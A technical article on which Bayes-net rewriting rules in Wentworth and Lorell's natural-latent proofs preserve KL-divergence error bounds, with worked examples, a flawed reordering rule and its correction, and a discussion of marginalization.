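# Which Bayes-net rewrite rules in natural-latent proofs keep an error bound

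## What a diagram asserts and how its error is measured

A latent variable is a quantity that a modeller adds to a probabilistic model to explain the observables, such as the bias behind a run of die rolls or the temperature behind the motion of many gas molecules. Two modellers can agree on every prediction about the observables and still use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when the first modeller's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, given only that the second's accounts for all the dependence between two agreed observables. Their answer is that the guarantee holds exactly when the first modeller's latent is a "natural latent", meaning that it too accounts for all the dependence and that its value can be worked out from either observable alone. Their standard example is temperature, for two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium.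 They have in mind translation between people, between an old scientific theory and its successor, and between a person and an AI system.

Few real systems meet such conditions exactly, so the theorems are only useful if they tolerate small errors. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who publish most of this work on the forum LessWrong, prove them by drawing Bayes nets and rewriting one into another, with an error bound attached to each net. Whether the bound stays small depends on the rewriting rule. It is easy to get this wrong. Their post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now opens with a note that a step in its proof was invalid, though the theorem has since got a new proof.

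### A diagram as a property of a distribution

A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows between them that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. Usually, someone draws the arrows first, then supplies the probability of each variable given its parents and multiplies these to get the joint distribution. *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a textbook chapter, motivates this approach by showing that it can take fewer numbers to specify a distribution. A joint distribution over n coin tosses takes about 2ⁿ numbers in general, but only n if the tosses are independent.

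Natural-latent proofs run the other way round. In the forum post that sets out the rewriting rules, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, the joint distribution P comes first, and a diagram is a property that P may or may not have. P satisfies the diagram if P equals the product of each variable's probability given its parents, where all of those conditional probabilities come from P itself. The diagram A → B → C is then shorthand for one equation,

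P(A,B,C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|B),

and the arrows carry no causal meaning.

A diagram constrains a distribution only through the arrows it lacks. If there is an arrow between every pair of variables, the diagram's equation is the chain rule of probability, P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A,B), which every distribution satisfies. An arrow allows one variable to depend on another but doesn't require it, so three independent coins satisfy every diagram over three variables. One distribution can therefore satisfy many diagrams, including some that would seem to be competing theories if they were causal models. A proof starts from several diagrams that P satisfies and derives another that P must also satisfy.

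### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Three quantities do all the measuring, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit.

The entropy of X is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), the average uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 1% of the time has 0.01 × 6.644 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.0808 bits, most of it from the rare outcome. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. It is zero exactly when Y is a function of X.

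Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Suppose a bag holds a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and someone draws one at random and tosses it twice, with results X1 and X2. If the coin is unknown, the first result determines the second, so I(X1;X2) = 1 bit. Someone who knows the coin already knows both results, so I(X1;X2|coin) = 0.

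The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. It is the average number of extra bits per sample that a code designed for Q uses on data from P. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is ½ log(2/3) + ½ log 2 = 0.2075 bits. With the roles swapped, it is 0.1887 bits, so the order of the arguments matters. The true distribution always goes first here.

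### Two test distributions

Two small distributions over three binary variables serve as test cases for the rules.

In the *parity triple*, A and B are independent fair coins and C is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

In the *noisy copies*, A is a fair coin, and B and C each copy A with an independent 1% chance of a flip, so H(B|A) is the 0.0808 bits computed above. B differs from C when exactly one of them has flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so H(B|C) is 0.1403 bits. The other values follow by subtraction.

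| Quantity (bits) | Parity triple | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| H(A), H(B), H(C) | 1 each | 1 each |
| H(A,B,C) | 2 | 1.1616 |
| H(B∣A) | 1 | 0.0808 |
| H(C∣B) | 1 | 0.1403 |
| H(A∣B,C) | 0 | 0.0213 |
| I(A;B) | 0 | 0.9192 |
| I(B;C) | 0 | 0.8597 |
| I(B;C∣A) | 1 | 0 |
| I(A;C∣B) | 1 | 0.0595 |

Conditioning on A removes all the dependence between B and C in the noisy copies, but creates one bit of dependence between them in the parity triple, where they were independent before. Intuitions about information "flowing" from one variable to another tend to come from cases like the noisy copies, and they fail in the parity triple.

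### The error of a diagram

The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from P to the product that the diagram prescribes:

error = D( P ‖ Πᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) ).

The error is zero exactly when P satisfies the diagram. It is finite for any P on finitely many outcomes, because every factor of the product is positive at each outcome with positive probability under P.

The formula becomes much more useful when it splits into one term per variable. Since the arrows form no loop, there is at least one way to number the variables so that every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one. Fix such an order. The chain rule writes P as the product of P(Xᵢ | all earlier variables). Divide by the diagram's product, take the logarithm and average over P, and the error becomes

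Σᵢ [ H(Xᵢ | parents) − H(Xᵢ | all earlier variables) ].

The parents are themselves among the earlier variables, so each bracket is by definition a conditional mutual information:

error = Σᵢ I( Xᵢ ; earlier non-parents | parents ).

Each term measures the error from the arrows missing at one variable. No term can be negative, so if the total is small, every term is small. Wentworth and Lorell begin several of their proofs with the same decomposition, written as a sum of expected divergences.

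The order of the variables affects the individual terms but not their total, because the total equals the sum of H(Xᵢ | parents) minus the joint entropy of all the variables, which doesn't depend on the order. For the noisy copies and the diagram with three variables and no arrows, the terms in the order A, B, C are 0, I(A;B) = 0.9192 and I(C;A,B) = 0.9192. In the order B, C, A they are 0, 0.8597 and 0.9787. Both add up to 1.8384 bits. Every arrow must point forwards in the chosen order, since otherwise a parent would be missing from the earlier variables and the last step of the derivation would fail.

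The only topological order of the chain A → B → C is A, B, C. A has no earlier variables and B's only predecessor is its parent, so their error terms are zero. C has one earlier non-parent, A, so the total error is I(C;A|B).

Under the parity triple this is 1 bit. A direct calculation agrees, since each of the four possible outcomes has probability 1/4, the product gives it ½ · ½ · ½ = 1/8, and the logarithm of the ratio is 1. Under the noisy copies the error is 0.0595 bits, and almost all of it comes from one rare event, as is quite often the case with KL errors. With probability 0.0099, B flips and C does not. The product P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|B) predicts C from B alone, so it gives C's actual value a probability of 0.0198, while the true probability given A is 0.99. The ratio is 50, so this event contributes 0.0099 × log 50 = 0.0559 bits. The other outcomes add less than 0.004 bits in total.

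The chain B → A → C, by contrast, has error I(C;B|A) = 0 under the noisy copies, because its middle variable is A. The fork B ← A → C has the same error.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X1 and X2 be two observables and Λ a latent. *Mediation* is the condition that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Its diagram is X1 ← Λ → X2. In the order Λ, X1, X2, only the last variable has an earlier non-parent, so the error is

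I(X1;X2|Λ).

*Redundancy* is the condition that either observable alone carries everything the two together reveal about Λ. It takes two diagrams. In X1 → X2 → Λ the second observable screens off the first, and in X2 → X1 → Λ the roles are reversed. Both are chains, so the errors are

I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1).

A latent that satisfies mediation and both redundancy diagrams is a *stochastic natural latent*. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that introduced the idea, uses these conditions, which allow a latent to contain irrelevant noise. The post includes an example: if the bias of a coin qualifies, so does the bias together with the amount of rain in Honolulu on a particular day, because the rain is unrelated to the flips and changes none of the three errors. Two stochastic natural latents for the same observables therefore need not determine each other.

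A *deterministic natural latent* keeps the mediation condition and replaces redundancy with a stronger demand, that each observable nearly fixes the value of Λ. The errors are

H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* expresses the deterministic conditions as diagrams by drawing one variable twice. In Λ ← X1 → Λ, the two appearances of Λ are treated as separate variables that are always equal. The decomposition gives this diagram an error of I(Λ;Λ|X1), which equals H(Λ|X1) because the mutual information between a variable and its copy is the variable's entropy. The Honolulu trick no longer works, because the flips do not reveal the rainfall. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger, since I(Λ;X1|X2) cannot exceed H(Λ|X2).

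"Nearly fixes" means low conditional entropy here. The post leaves open whether that implies a function of the observable which equals Λ with high probability. It does, because guessing the most likely value of Λ given X1 fails with probability at most half of H(Λ|X1) in bits. The converse is false, because a guess can be right 99% of the time while the remaining 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values, which makes the conditional entropy about 10 bits.

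Either half of the definition is trivial to satisfy on its own. The table covers four latents, with B and C from the noisy copies as the observables.

| Latent Λ | Mediation I(B;C∣Λ) | Redundancy I(Λ;B∣C) | Redundancy I(Λ;C∣B) | H(Λ∣B) | H(Λ∣C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0.8597 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B itself | 0 | 0.1403 | 0 | 0 | 0.1403 |
| A | 0 | 0.0595 | 0.0595 | 0.0808 | 0.0808 |
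| A and an unrelated die roll | 0 | 0.0595 | 0.0595 | 2.666 | 2.666 |

A constant is perfectly redundant but mediates nothing. B mediates perfectly, since knowing B leaves no uncertainty about it, but C does not quite determine B. A does reasonably well on every measure. The die roll leaves the stochastic errors unchanged but makes the deterministic ones much larger.

These error measures can be much stricter than the verbal descriptions suggest. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of a biased die rolled 1000 times and then another 1000 times, with the bias, "to reasonable precision", as the natural latent. The errors are easier to compute for a coin whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1, with n flips in each batch. Mediation is exact. But the information that n flips carry about the bias grows like ½ log n, so a second batch of the same size adds about half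 a bit, and the redundancy error approaches 0.5 bits rather than zero as n grows. Rounding the bias can reduce that error, but mediation is then no longer exact, because both batches still depend on the digits that were rounded off.

A good estimate also can't automatically replace the quantity it estimates. *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that the average frequencies over all the rolls of a die, together with all the rolls but one, determine the missing roll. In the coin example, let Λ be the total number of heads in two batches of 1000 flips. The total and one batch's count determine the other batch's count exactly. The total estimates the bias very well, but its last few digits produce a mediation error of about 5 bits and redundancy errors of about 6 bits each.

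### What it takes to survive approximation

A rewriting rule has one or more diagrams as premises and another as its conclusion. Suppose the premises hold to within errors ε₁, …, εₖ. The rule *survives approximation* if there is a fixed constant K such that, for every distribution,

error of the conclusion ≤ K · (ε₁ + … + εₖ).

This is a linear error bound. K may depend on the shape of the diagrams, but not on the distribution or on how many values each variable can take, because a latent in these proofs could be a single bit or the complete state of a gas.

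Every case gets one of three verdicts. The best is that the conclusion's error is no larger than the premise's, so a proof can use the rule any number of times without adding error. The second is that the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors, perhaps with some of them counted a fixed number of times. A proof with a handful of such steps still ends with a usable bound. The third is that no such bound exists.

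A rule can receive that last verdict in two ways. It may be false even when its premises hold exactly, and one distribution with zero error in the premises and positive error in the conclusion is enough to show this. For example, the parity triple refutes the rule that three variables are jointly independent whenever every pair of them is. All three pairwise errors are zero, but the joint error is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

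The other way a rule can fail is harder to spot. A rule can be a correct theorem about exact diagrams and still have no linear bound, because the theorem only covers the case where every premise error is zero. If the conclusion's error could be as large as the square root of the premise's, then a premise error of one millionth of a bit would allow a conclusion error of one thousandth of a bit, which is a thousand times larger, and this ratio would grow without limit as the premise error shrank. Proving this kind of failure takes a family of distributions, not just one, in which the premise errors shrink towards zero faster than the conclusion's error.

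Unlike the parity triple, the noisy copies have small but nonzero errors, so they give a numerical example of a bound and its slack. Even if a rule passes on both distributions, establishing a bound for it requires a proof that covers every distribution.

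## Rewriting a single diagram: rerooting, added arrows and reordering

The simplest rules turn one diagram into another over the same variables. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* introduces its first rule with an assembly line, where X1 to X4 are the states of a widget after each of four steps. If earlier mistakes affect a step only through the state in which the widget arrives, P satisfies X1 → X2 → X3 → X4. It also satisfies X1 ← X2 ← X3 → X4, in which X3 is the root, the variable without parents.

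We can sample from P using the second diagram by drawing X3 first, then X2 given X3, X1 given X2, and X4 given X3, even though mistakes don't travel back in time from X3 to X2 and X1. The two diagrams would give different predictions if an engineer tampered with one of the steps. But they are equivalent as properties of P, meaning every distribution that satisfies one also satisfies the other.

### Rerooting chains and trees

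Moving the root by one place takes one line of algebra. For any two variables,

P(x) · P(y|x) = P(x,y) = P(y) · P(x|y).

The product for the original chain starts with P(x1) · P(x2|x1). Replacing these two factors with P(x2) · P(x1|x2) gives the product for X1 ← X2 → X3 → X4. Doing the same with X2 and X3 moves the root to X3.

This identity holds for every P, even one that doesn't satisfy the chain. The old and new diagrams therefore give the same product, so rerooting any number of times leaves the error, which is the divergence from P to that product, unchanged.

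Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, illustrate equivalence with four diagrams over three variables. Three of them are rerootings of one chain. In the fourth, both arrows point at the middle variable, which makes it a *collider*. The errors under the two test distributions are:

| Diagram | Parity triple (bits) | Noisy copies (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 1 | 0.0595 |
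| A ← B → C | 1 | 0.0595 |
| A ← B ← C | 1 | 0.0595 |
| A → B ← C | 0 | 0.9192 |

The collider diagram has error I(A;C), and the other three have error I(A;C|B). The parity triple satisfies the collider diagram exactly and violates the others by one bit.

Rerooting also works for trees, in which every variable except the root has exactly one parent. The root has no parents and its child has no other parent, so the same identity turns the arrow between them round. To move the root further, repeat this along the path to the new root. Entropies give another way to see it. Since H(X|parent) = H(X) − I(X;parent), the error of a tree is

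Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X1,…,Xn) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ) over all linked pairs,

and this formula doesn't mention the direction of any arrow. For the noisy copies, the first two terms come to 1.8384 bits. Linking A–B and B–C takes off 0.9192 and 0.8597 and leaves the 0.0595 in the table. Linking A–B and A–C takes off all of it.

The diagrams that define natural latents are all small trees. Mediation, X1 ← Λ → X2, has the same error as the chain X1 → Λ → X2, and the redundancy diagram X1 → X2 → Λ has the same error as Λ → X2 → X1. Rerooting is useful because rules that combine several diagrams tend to require arrows that fit one common order.

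### Transfer from an exact model

For other rewritings it helps to bring in a second distribution. Suppose that Q satisfies a diagram exactly, and that P is close to Q. *Factorization transfer* is the rule that P then satisfies the diagram approximately, with

error of the diagram under P ≤ D(P‖Q).

For example, someone might model a series of die rolls as fair and independent when the die is slightly biased and successive rolls are weakly correlated. If the divergence from the real distribution to the model is at most ε bits, the real rolls are independent to within ε bits.

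To prove the rule, let R be the product that the diagram prescribes, built from P's own conditionals. Then

log(P/Q) = log(P/R) + log(R/Q).

Average both sides over P. The left side becomes D(P‖Q), and the first term on the right becomes the diagram's error. For the second term, note that R and Q are both products over the same diagram, so their ratio splits into one factor per variable. This gives

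D(P‖Q) = error + Σᵢ E[ D( P(Xᵢ|parents) ‖ Q(Xᵢ|parents) ) ].

Every term in the sum is a divergence, so none is negative, and the inequality follows. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same inequality by splitting D(P‖Q) into one term per variable and subtracting these divergences. The inequality holds trivially if D(P‖Q) is infinite.

The equation implies that a diagram's error is the smallest divergence from P to any distribution that satisfies the diagram. R satisfies the diagram, and the sum vanishes when Q = R. Choosing the wrong conditionals makes the sum positive and so increases the divergence.

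In the noisy-copies example, suppose Q factors over the chain A → B → C and has the right distribution for A and B, but C differs from B 10% of the time instead of the true 1.98%. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.1340 bits. The chain's own error accounts for 0.0595 bits, which no choice of conditionals could remove, and the wrong flip rate accounts for the other 0.0745.

The proof requires Q to satisfy the diagram exactly. If Q satisfies it only approximately, Q is no longer the product of its conditionals, and the last term no longer splits into divergences.

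### The bookkeeping theorem

The 2023 post listed several "bookkeeping rules" for deducing one diagram from another and left most of the proofs to the reader. In October 2024, Wentworth posted a comment under *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* with a theorem that covers all of them. If every distribution that factors over diagram 1 also factors over diagram 2, then for every P,

error of diagram 2 ≤ error of diagram 1.

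Let Q be the product that diagram 1 gives for P, so that D(P‖Q) is by definition the error of diagram 1. Q factors over diagram 1, so by assumption it also factors over diagram 2. By factorization transfer, P's error on diagram 2 is then at most D(P‖Q).

A rule with one premise needs no separate argument about approximation. If it holds for exact diagrams, it also holds for approximate ones with constant K = 1, so the conclusion's error is at most the premise's error and can't grow like its square root. When diagrams 1 and 2 are equivalent, the theorem applies in both directions and their errors are equal.

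The argument doesn't extend to two premises. Each premise has its own product, and P may be close to both products without being close to any single distribution that satisfies both diagrams, so rules that combine diagrams need separate proofs.

When one variable appears twice in a diagram, as in Λ ← X → Λ, the two appearances are independent given X in the diagram's product distribution, so they can differ even if they are always equal under P. The theorem therefore covers only implications that still hold when the two appearances are treated as separate variables.

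### Adding arrows and reading off independencies

Adding an arrow is the easiest application, provided that it doesn't create a loop. A distribution that satisfies a diagram also satisfies any diagram with extra arrows, because an arrow only permits a dependence. By the bookkeeping theorem the error can't rise. The exact change is easy to compute too. Adding W → Y replaces H(Y|parents) with H(Y|parents, W) and changes nothing else, so the error falls by

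I(Y;W|parents of Y).

Under the noisy copies, the diagram with no arrows has an error of 1.8384 bits. Adding A → B halves the error, and then adding A → C brings it to zero. Under the parity triple, the diagram with no arrows has an error of 1 bit. Adding A → C doesn't change the error, because A and C are independent, but then adding B → C brings it to zero. An arrow that doesn't reduce the error by itself can therefore reduce it in combination with another arrow.

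Adding an arrow produces a diagram that is not equivalent to the original, a concern one reader of the 2023 post raised. The new diagram is less informative because it rules out fewer distributions. The proofs still work because they only require every distribution that satisfies the old diagram to satisfy the new one.

Another bookkeeping rule concerns single independencies. A diagram often implies independencies that aren't obvious from its product, and *d-separation* (the d stands for "directional") is the standard test for them. Consider any path of arrows between X and Y, ignoring which way they point. A set of variables S blocks the path in either of these cases:

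- some variable on the path is in S and is not a collider on that path
- some collider on the path is outside S, and so are all its descendants, the variables one can reach from it by following arrows forwards.

If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates them, so X and Y are independent given S in every distribution that satisfies the diagram.

In the fork B ← A → C, conditioning on A blocks the only path between B and C. In A → C ← B, the path between A and B is blocked until we condition on C or one of its descendants. For example, if C is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, learning C makes each flip informative about the other, and learning a noisy report of C has a weaker version of the same effect.

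In the approximate version, I(X;Y|S) is at most the error of the whole diagram. Let R again be the diagram's product. Under R, X and Y are independent given S. Ignoring the other variables cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence of P from R on X, Y and S alone is at most the original error. Factorization transfer for the diagram X ← S → Y then gives the bound.

The chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 makes it possible to check this by hand. X2 d-separates X1 from X4, and the chain's error is I(X3;X1|X2) + I(X4;X1,X2|X3). By the chain rule,

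I(X1;X4|X2) ≤ I(X1;X3|X2) + I(X1;X4|X2,X3).

The first term on the right equals the error's first term, and the second is at most the error's second term, so the bound holds.

d-separation also gives a mechanical way to check whether one diagram implies another. Verma and Pearl describe each diagram by a list of independencies that completely characterizes it. One such list takes the variables in an order that fits the arrows and requires each variable to be independent of its earlier non-parents given its parents. Diagram 1 implies diagram 2 exactly when every independence on diagram 2's list passes the d-separation test in diagram 1. The test for each item takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, so a computer can check proposed rules of this type very quickly.

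### The reordering rule that failed

The 2023 post included one bookkeeping rule that would have failed this check. The rule applied to fully connected groups of variables, meaning groups with an arrow between every two variables. The post claimed that any reordering of the variables within such a group would not increase the error, as long as no loop appeared.

The rule looks valid because arrows inside a fully connected group don't constrain how its members depend on each other, and the chain rule of probability works in any order. The error went unnoticed until a reader tried to improve on the post's main example, a proof about two latents for the same observables. The original proof assumes that the two latents are independent given the observables. The reader posted a diagrammatic proof that seemed not to need this assumption, and said they were confused.

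One of the post's authors replied with a counterexample in which the variables were strings of bits, and some bits were the exclusive-or of bits in other strings. The variables satisfied all the premises of the new proof but violated its conclusion, and the author traced the failure to a reordering step. The reader answered that this step only reversed an arrow inside a fully connected group, which the rule permitted. The author agreed, and the rule itself was wrong. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* now has a correction at that point, with thanks to a commenter called Oli for helping to find the error.

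The parity triple is enough to refute the rule. Start from A → C ← B. The variables A and C form a fully connected group of two, so the rule allows C to come before A:

A → C ← B becomes B → C → A.

There is no loop. The first diagram has error I(A;B) = 0, since A and B are separate coins. The second diagram is a chain and has error I(A;B|C) = 1 bit.

The first diagram has no error, so no linear bound on the second diagram's error can exist. A fixed allowance, such as one bit per use, doesn't work either. If A and B are strings of n fair coin flips and C is their bitwise exclusive-or, the first diagram still has no error, but the second is off by n bits.

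The chain-rule argument fails here because B is a parent of C but not of A. The factors for A and C in the original diagram are therefore P(A) and P(C|A,B). If both were conditional on B, or neither was, their product would be a joint probability of A and C, which could be factored in the other order.

### Which arrows can change direction

A general formula for reversing one arrow makes the correct condition clear. Take an arrow X → Y, let S be the parents of X, and let T be the parents of Y other than X. Before the reversal these two variables contribute H(X|S) + H(Y|X,T) to the error. Afterwards they contribute H(Y|T) + H(X|Y,S). The other variables keep their parents, so the total changes by

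I(X;Y|T) − I(X;Y|S).

For A → C ← B, reversing the arrow from A to C changes the error by I(A;C|B) − I(A;C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, as found above. The change can be negative for some distributions, but we can't assume that in a proof.

If S and T are the same set, the change is zero for every distribution. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering 2013, first published in 1995) calls such an arrow *covered*, meaning that Y has exactly the same parents as X, apart from X itself. The paper proves that reversing a single arrow gives an equivalent diagram if and only if the arrow is covered.

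His proof of the "only if" part compares the colliders in the two diagrams, and it converts easily into numerical counterexamples. Suppose that X → Y is not covered and that reversing it creates no loop. If Y has a parent Z that isn't a parent of X, let X and Z be independent fair coins, let Y be their exclusive-or, and hold every other variable constant. If X has a parent W that isn't a parent of Y, let W, X and Y be copies of one fair coin, and again hold every other variable constant. In both cases the original diagram has zero error and the reversed one has an error of 1 bit. So reversing an arrow either adds no error for any distribution or has no error bound.

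The noisy copies are an example of the second type of failure with less artificial numbers. They satisfy B → A → C exactly, but reversing A → C gives B → A ← C, whose error is I(B;C) = 0.8597 bits.

For a larger group, it is enough that all members have the same parents outside the group. Their factors then multiply to P(group|outside parents), which the chain rule can split in any order. Reordering also cannot create a loop through outside variables. A path that left the group and came back would have to return through a shared parent, which also points to the member where the path left, so the original diagram would already have had a loop. The correction in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the special case in which no arrows enter the group, which was enough to keep the original version of the main example valid. The correction leaves the most general version open, but older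 work on Bayes nets already establishes when two diagrams are equivalent.

Under Verma and Pearl's criterion, two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders A → C ← B in which A and B are not linked. The last condition confused people in the discussion under the 2023 post for a while. One participant objected that all fully connected diagrams are equivalent even though their arrows collide in different places. That is true and consistent with the criterion, because the two parents of a collider in a fully connected diagram are always linked.

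Chickering turns this criterion into a procedure. A series of covered reversals can turn any diagram into any equivalent one, with one reversal for each arrow that points the other way in the second diagram. Each step starts by ordering the variables so that all arrows in the current diagram point forwards. The procedure then finds the first variable with an incoming arrow that needs reversing and, among those arrows, reverses the one that starts latest in the order. That arrow is always covered. Each reversal preserves the error exactly, so this gives a second proof that equivalent diagrams have equal errors, without using the bookkeeping theorem.

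Statisticians who learn Bayes nets from data rely on a version of the same fact. With N data points, a diagram's maximum log-likelihood is −N · Σ H(Xᵢ|parents), where the entropies are computed from the observed frequencies. Dividing this maximum log-likelihood by −N and subtracting the joint entropy gives the diagram's error. Chickering notes that equivalent diagrams always have the same maximum likelihood.

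### Repairing a reversal by adding arrows

An arrow X → Y that isn't covered can often be made so by adding arrows to X from all of Y's other parents, and to Y from all of X's parents. Added arrows never raise the error, and reversing X → Y then adds no error either. The author who conceded the mistake suggested something close to this after about a minute's thought, which was to add arrows between variables that shared a child before the reversal. That works for A → C ← B, but it isn't quite enough for B → A → C, where no two variables share a child until after the reversal.

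The repair works whenever reversing the arrow X → Y would not itself create a loop, which is the case when that arrow is the only directed path from X to Y. The variables can then be ordered so that every arrow points forwards and X comes immediately before Y. Their other parents all come before both of them in this order, so the new arrows point forwards too.

In the case of A → C ← B, the repair adds B → A. After the reversal, every pair of variables is linked, so the diagram holds for any distribution and its error is zero. This removes the only constraint in the original diagram, that A and B are independent.

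Larger diagrams can keep some of their content. Suppose P satisfies D → A → C ← B, where A, B and C are the parity triple and D is a copy of A with a 1% chance of a flip. Simply reversing A → C costs 1 bit, as before. The repair first adds B → A and D → C, which makes the arrow covered, and then reverses it. The only pair without a link is now B and D, so the new diagram has error I(B;D), which is zero here. For an arbitrary P, the error of the original diagram is

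I(B;D) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|A,B),

and the repair discards the last two terms. A later step can still use the independence of B and D, but it can't use the other two independencies unless it goes back to the original diagram.

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper doesn't list a separate reordering rule. Its bookkeeping theorem, stated in an appendix, covers every valid rewriting of one diagram into another. In a review of the 2023 post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether there is a full classification of rules for deducing Bayes nets from other Bayes nets. She suggested in the discussion that if a set of basic moves generated all such deductions, and the number of moves were bounded, checking a deduction would probably be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

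Whenever one diagram implies another over the same variables, a sequence of added arrows and covered reversals turns the first into the second. Meek conjectured this in 1997, and Chickering proved it in 2002. The repaired reversal is one such sequence. Kosoy's question also covers deductions from several diagrams at once, where these two moves are not enough.

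## Removing, merging and adding variables

Natural-latent proofs also need rules that change the list of variables, since rerooting, adding arrows and reversing arrows all keep it the same. A proof might start with a thousand die rolls and end with two of them, treat a batch of rolls as one variable, or add a second agent's latent to a diagram that has only the first agent's.

### Summing out a variable

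To remove a variable U, sum P over the values of U. This leaves the marginal distribution of the remaining variables, V. For any second distribution R over the same variables, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

D(P‖R) = D( P(V) ‖ R(V) ) + E[ D( P(U|V) ‖ R(U|V) ) ].

The last term is an average of divergences, so it can't be negative, and summing out U can't raise the divergence.

Now let R be the product that a diagram G prescribes for P. The left side is then the error of G, and R satisfies G exactly. Suppose some diagram G′ over V holds for the marginal of every distribution that satisfies G. R(V) then satisfies G′, and by factorization transfer

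error of G′ ≤ D( P(V) ‖ R(V) ) ≤ error of G.

So marginalization adds no error, but we still need a suitable G′. If U has no children, we can get one by deleting U and its incoming arrows, which reduces the error by exactly U's own term. Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, gives the general version of this case. If a set of variables contains all its own ancestors, the part of the diagram over that set describes the marginal exactly.

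In the mediation diagram for many observables, the only arrows go from Λ to each Xᵢ. None of the observables has children, so a latent that mediates between a thousand die rolls to within ε also mediates between any two of them to within ε.

Redundancy can fail when an observable is removed. For many observables, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* requires that each Xᵢ add no information about the latent once all the others are known. Let Λ be a fair coin, let X1 and X3 both equal Λ, and let X2 be a constant. All three redundancy errors are zero, because ignoring any one observable still leaves a copy of Λ. Removing X3 leaves X1 as the only copy, so the error for X1 is I(Λ;X1|X2) = 1 bit. We can't simply delete X3 from the diagram X1 → (X2,X3) → Λ because it is a parent of Λ.

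### Removing a variable that has children

The repaired reversal from the previous section handles this case. We go through U's children in topological order. For each child, we add whatever arrows make U's arrow to it covered, then reverse that arrow. U then has no children, so we can delete it. No step raises the error. Removing X2 from X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 this way gives X1 → X3 → X4.

The catch is in the graph, since the added arrows can discard independencies that the marginal still has. Consider

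A → B ← U → C ← D

and remove U. By d-separation, A is still independent of C and D together, and D is still independent of A and B together. No diagram over A, B, C and D expresses exactly these independencies:

- In any diagram, an arrow links two variables exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. Here this gives the links A–B, B–C and C–D.
- A and C are independent when we condition on nothing, so B must be a collider, which requires C → B.
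- B and D are also independent when we condition on nothing, so C must be a collider, which requires B → C.

The link between B and C can't point both ways. *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs* (2018) says it is well known that directed acyclic graphs are not closed under marginalization, and credits Richardson and Spirtes with a counterexample.

If we reverse U → B first, the procedure gives A → B → C ← D with an extra arrow A → C. The error of this diagram is I(D;A,B), so it still implies that D is independent of A and B, but it no longer implies that A and C are independent. If A and C are copies of one fair coin flip and B and D are constants, the new diagram has zero error, but I(A;C) is 1 bit.

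We can't leave out the extra arrow. Let A, D and U be independent fair coins, with B = A XOR U and C = D XOR U. The original diagram holds exactly, but A → B → C ← D has error I(C;A|B,D) = 1 bit.

### Keeping two diagrams, or using two-headed arrows

A proof can avoid the loss by keeping two diagrams. Reversing U → C first gives the mirror image, D → C → B ← A with an extra arrow D → B, whose error is I(A;C,D). Both diagrams hold to within the original error, and together they encode every remaining independency. However, B comes before C in one diagram and after it in the other, so the two have no shared order.

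The other option is a richer kind of graph. In a *mixed graph*, a two-headed arrow between two variables stands for a removed common cause, so the example becomes

A → B ↔ C ← D.

Latent projection is the standard way to build such a graph. It draws v → w if the arrow was already there or if a directed path leads from v to w through removed variables only. It draws v ↔ w if some removed variable has directed paths to both through removed variables only. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) states that the projection represents the d-separations among the remaining variables, and *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) notes that the order in which we remove variables doesn't matter.

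The 2023 post has no marginalization rule. A reader who asked about one pointed out that it would need two-headed arrows. The resulting mixed graph would also need a new error measure, because it doesn't define a product of each variable given its parents. One candidate is the divergence from P to the nearest distribution with the right independencies. By the argument above, the original error bounds this divergence too, but it wouldn't split conveniently into one term per variable.

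Even two-headed arrows don't keep every constraint that the original diagram imposes. In the set-up of Bell's theorem in physics, A and D are the settings of two distant instruments, B and C are their readings, and U is a hidden common cause. Let A, D and B be independent fair coins, and let C equal B unless A and D are both 1, in which case C differs from B. This distribution satisfies both of the diagrams above with zero error, so it has every independence in the mixed graph. But no choice of U comes close to satisfying the original diagram.

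To see why, add any U and let R be the product that the original diagram prescribes. Once U is fixed, R generates B from A alone and C from D alone. No such scheme can follow the rule for C in more than three of the four combinations of settings. R makes those combinations equally likely, so the rule holds with probability at most 3/4 under R, but it always holds under P. The divergence between P and R, measured only on whether the rule holds, is therefore at least log(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and the original diagram's error is at least this large.

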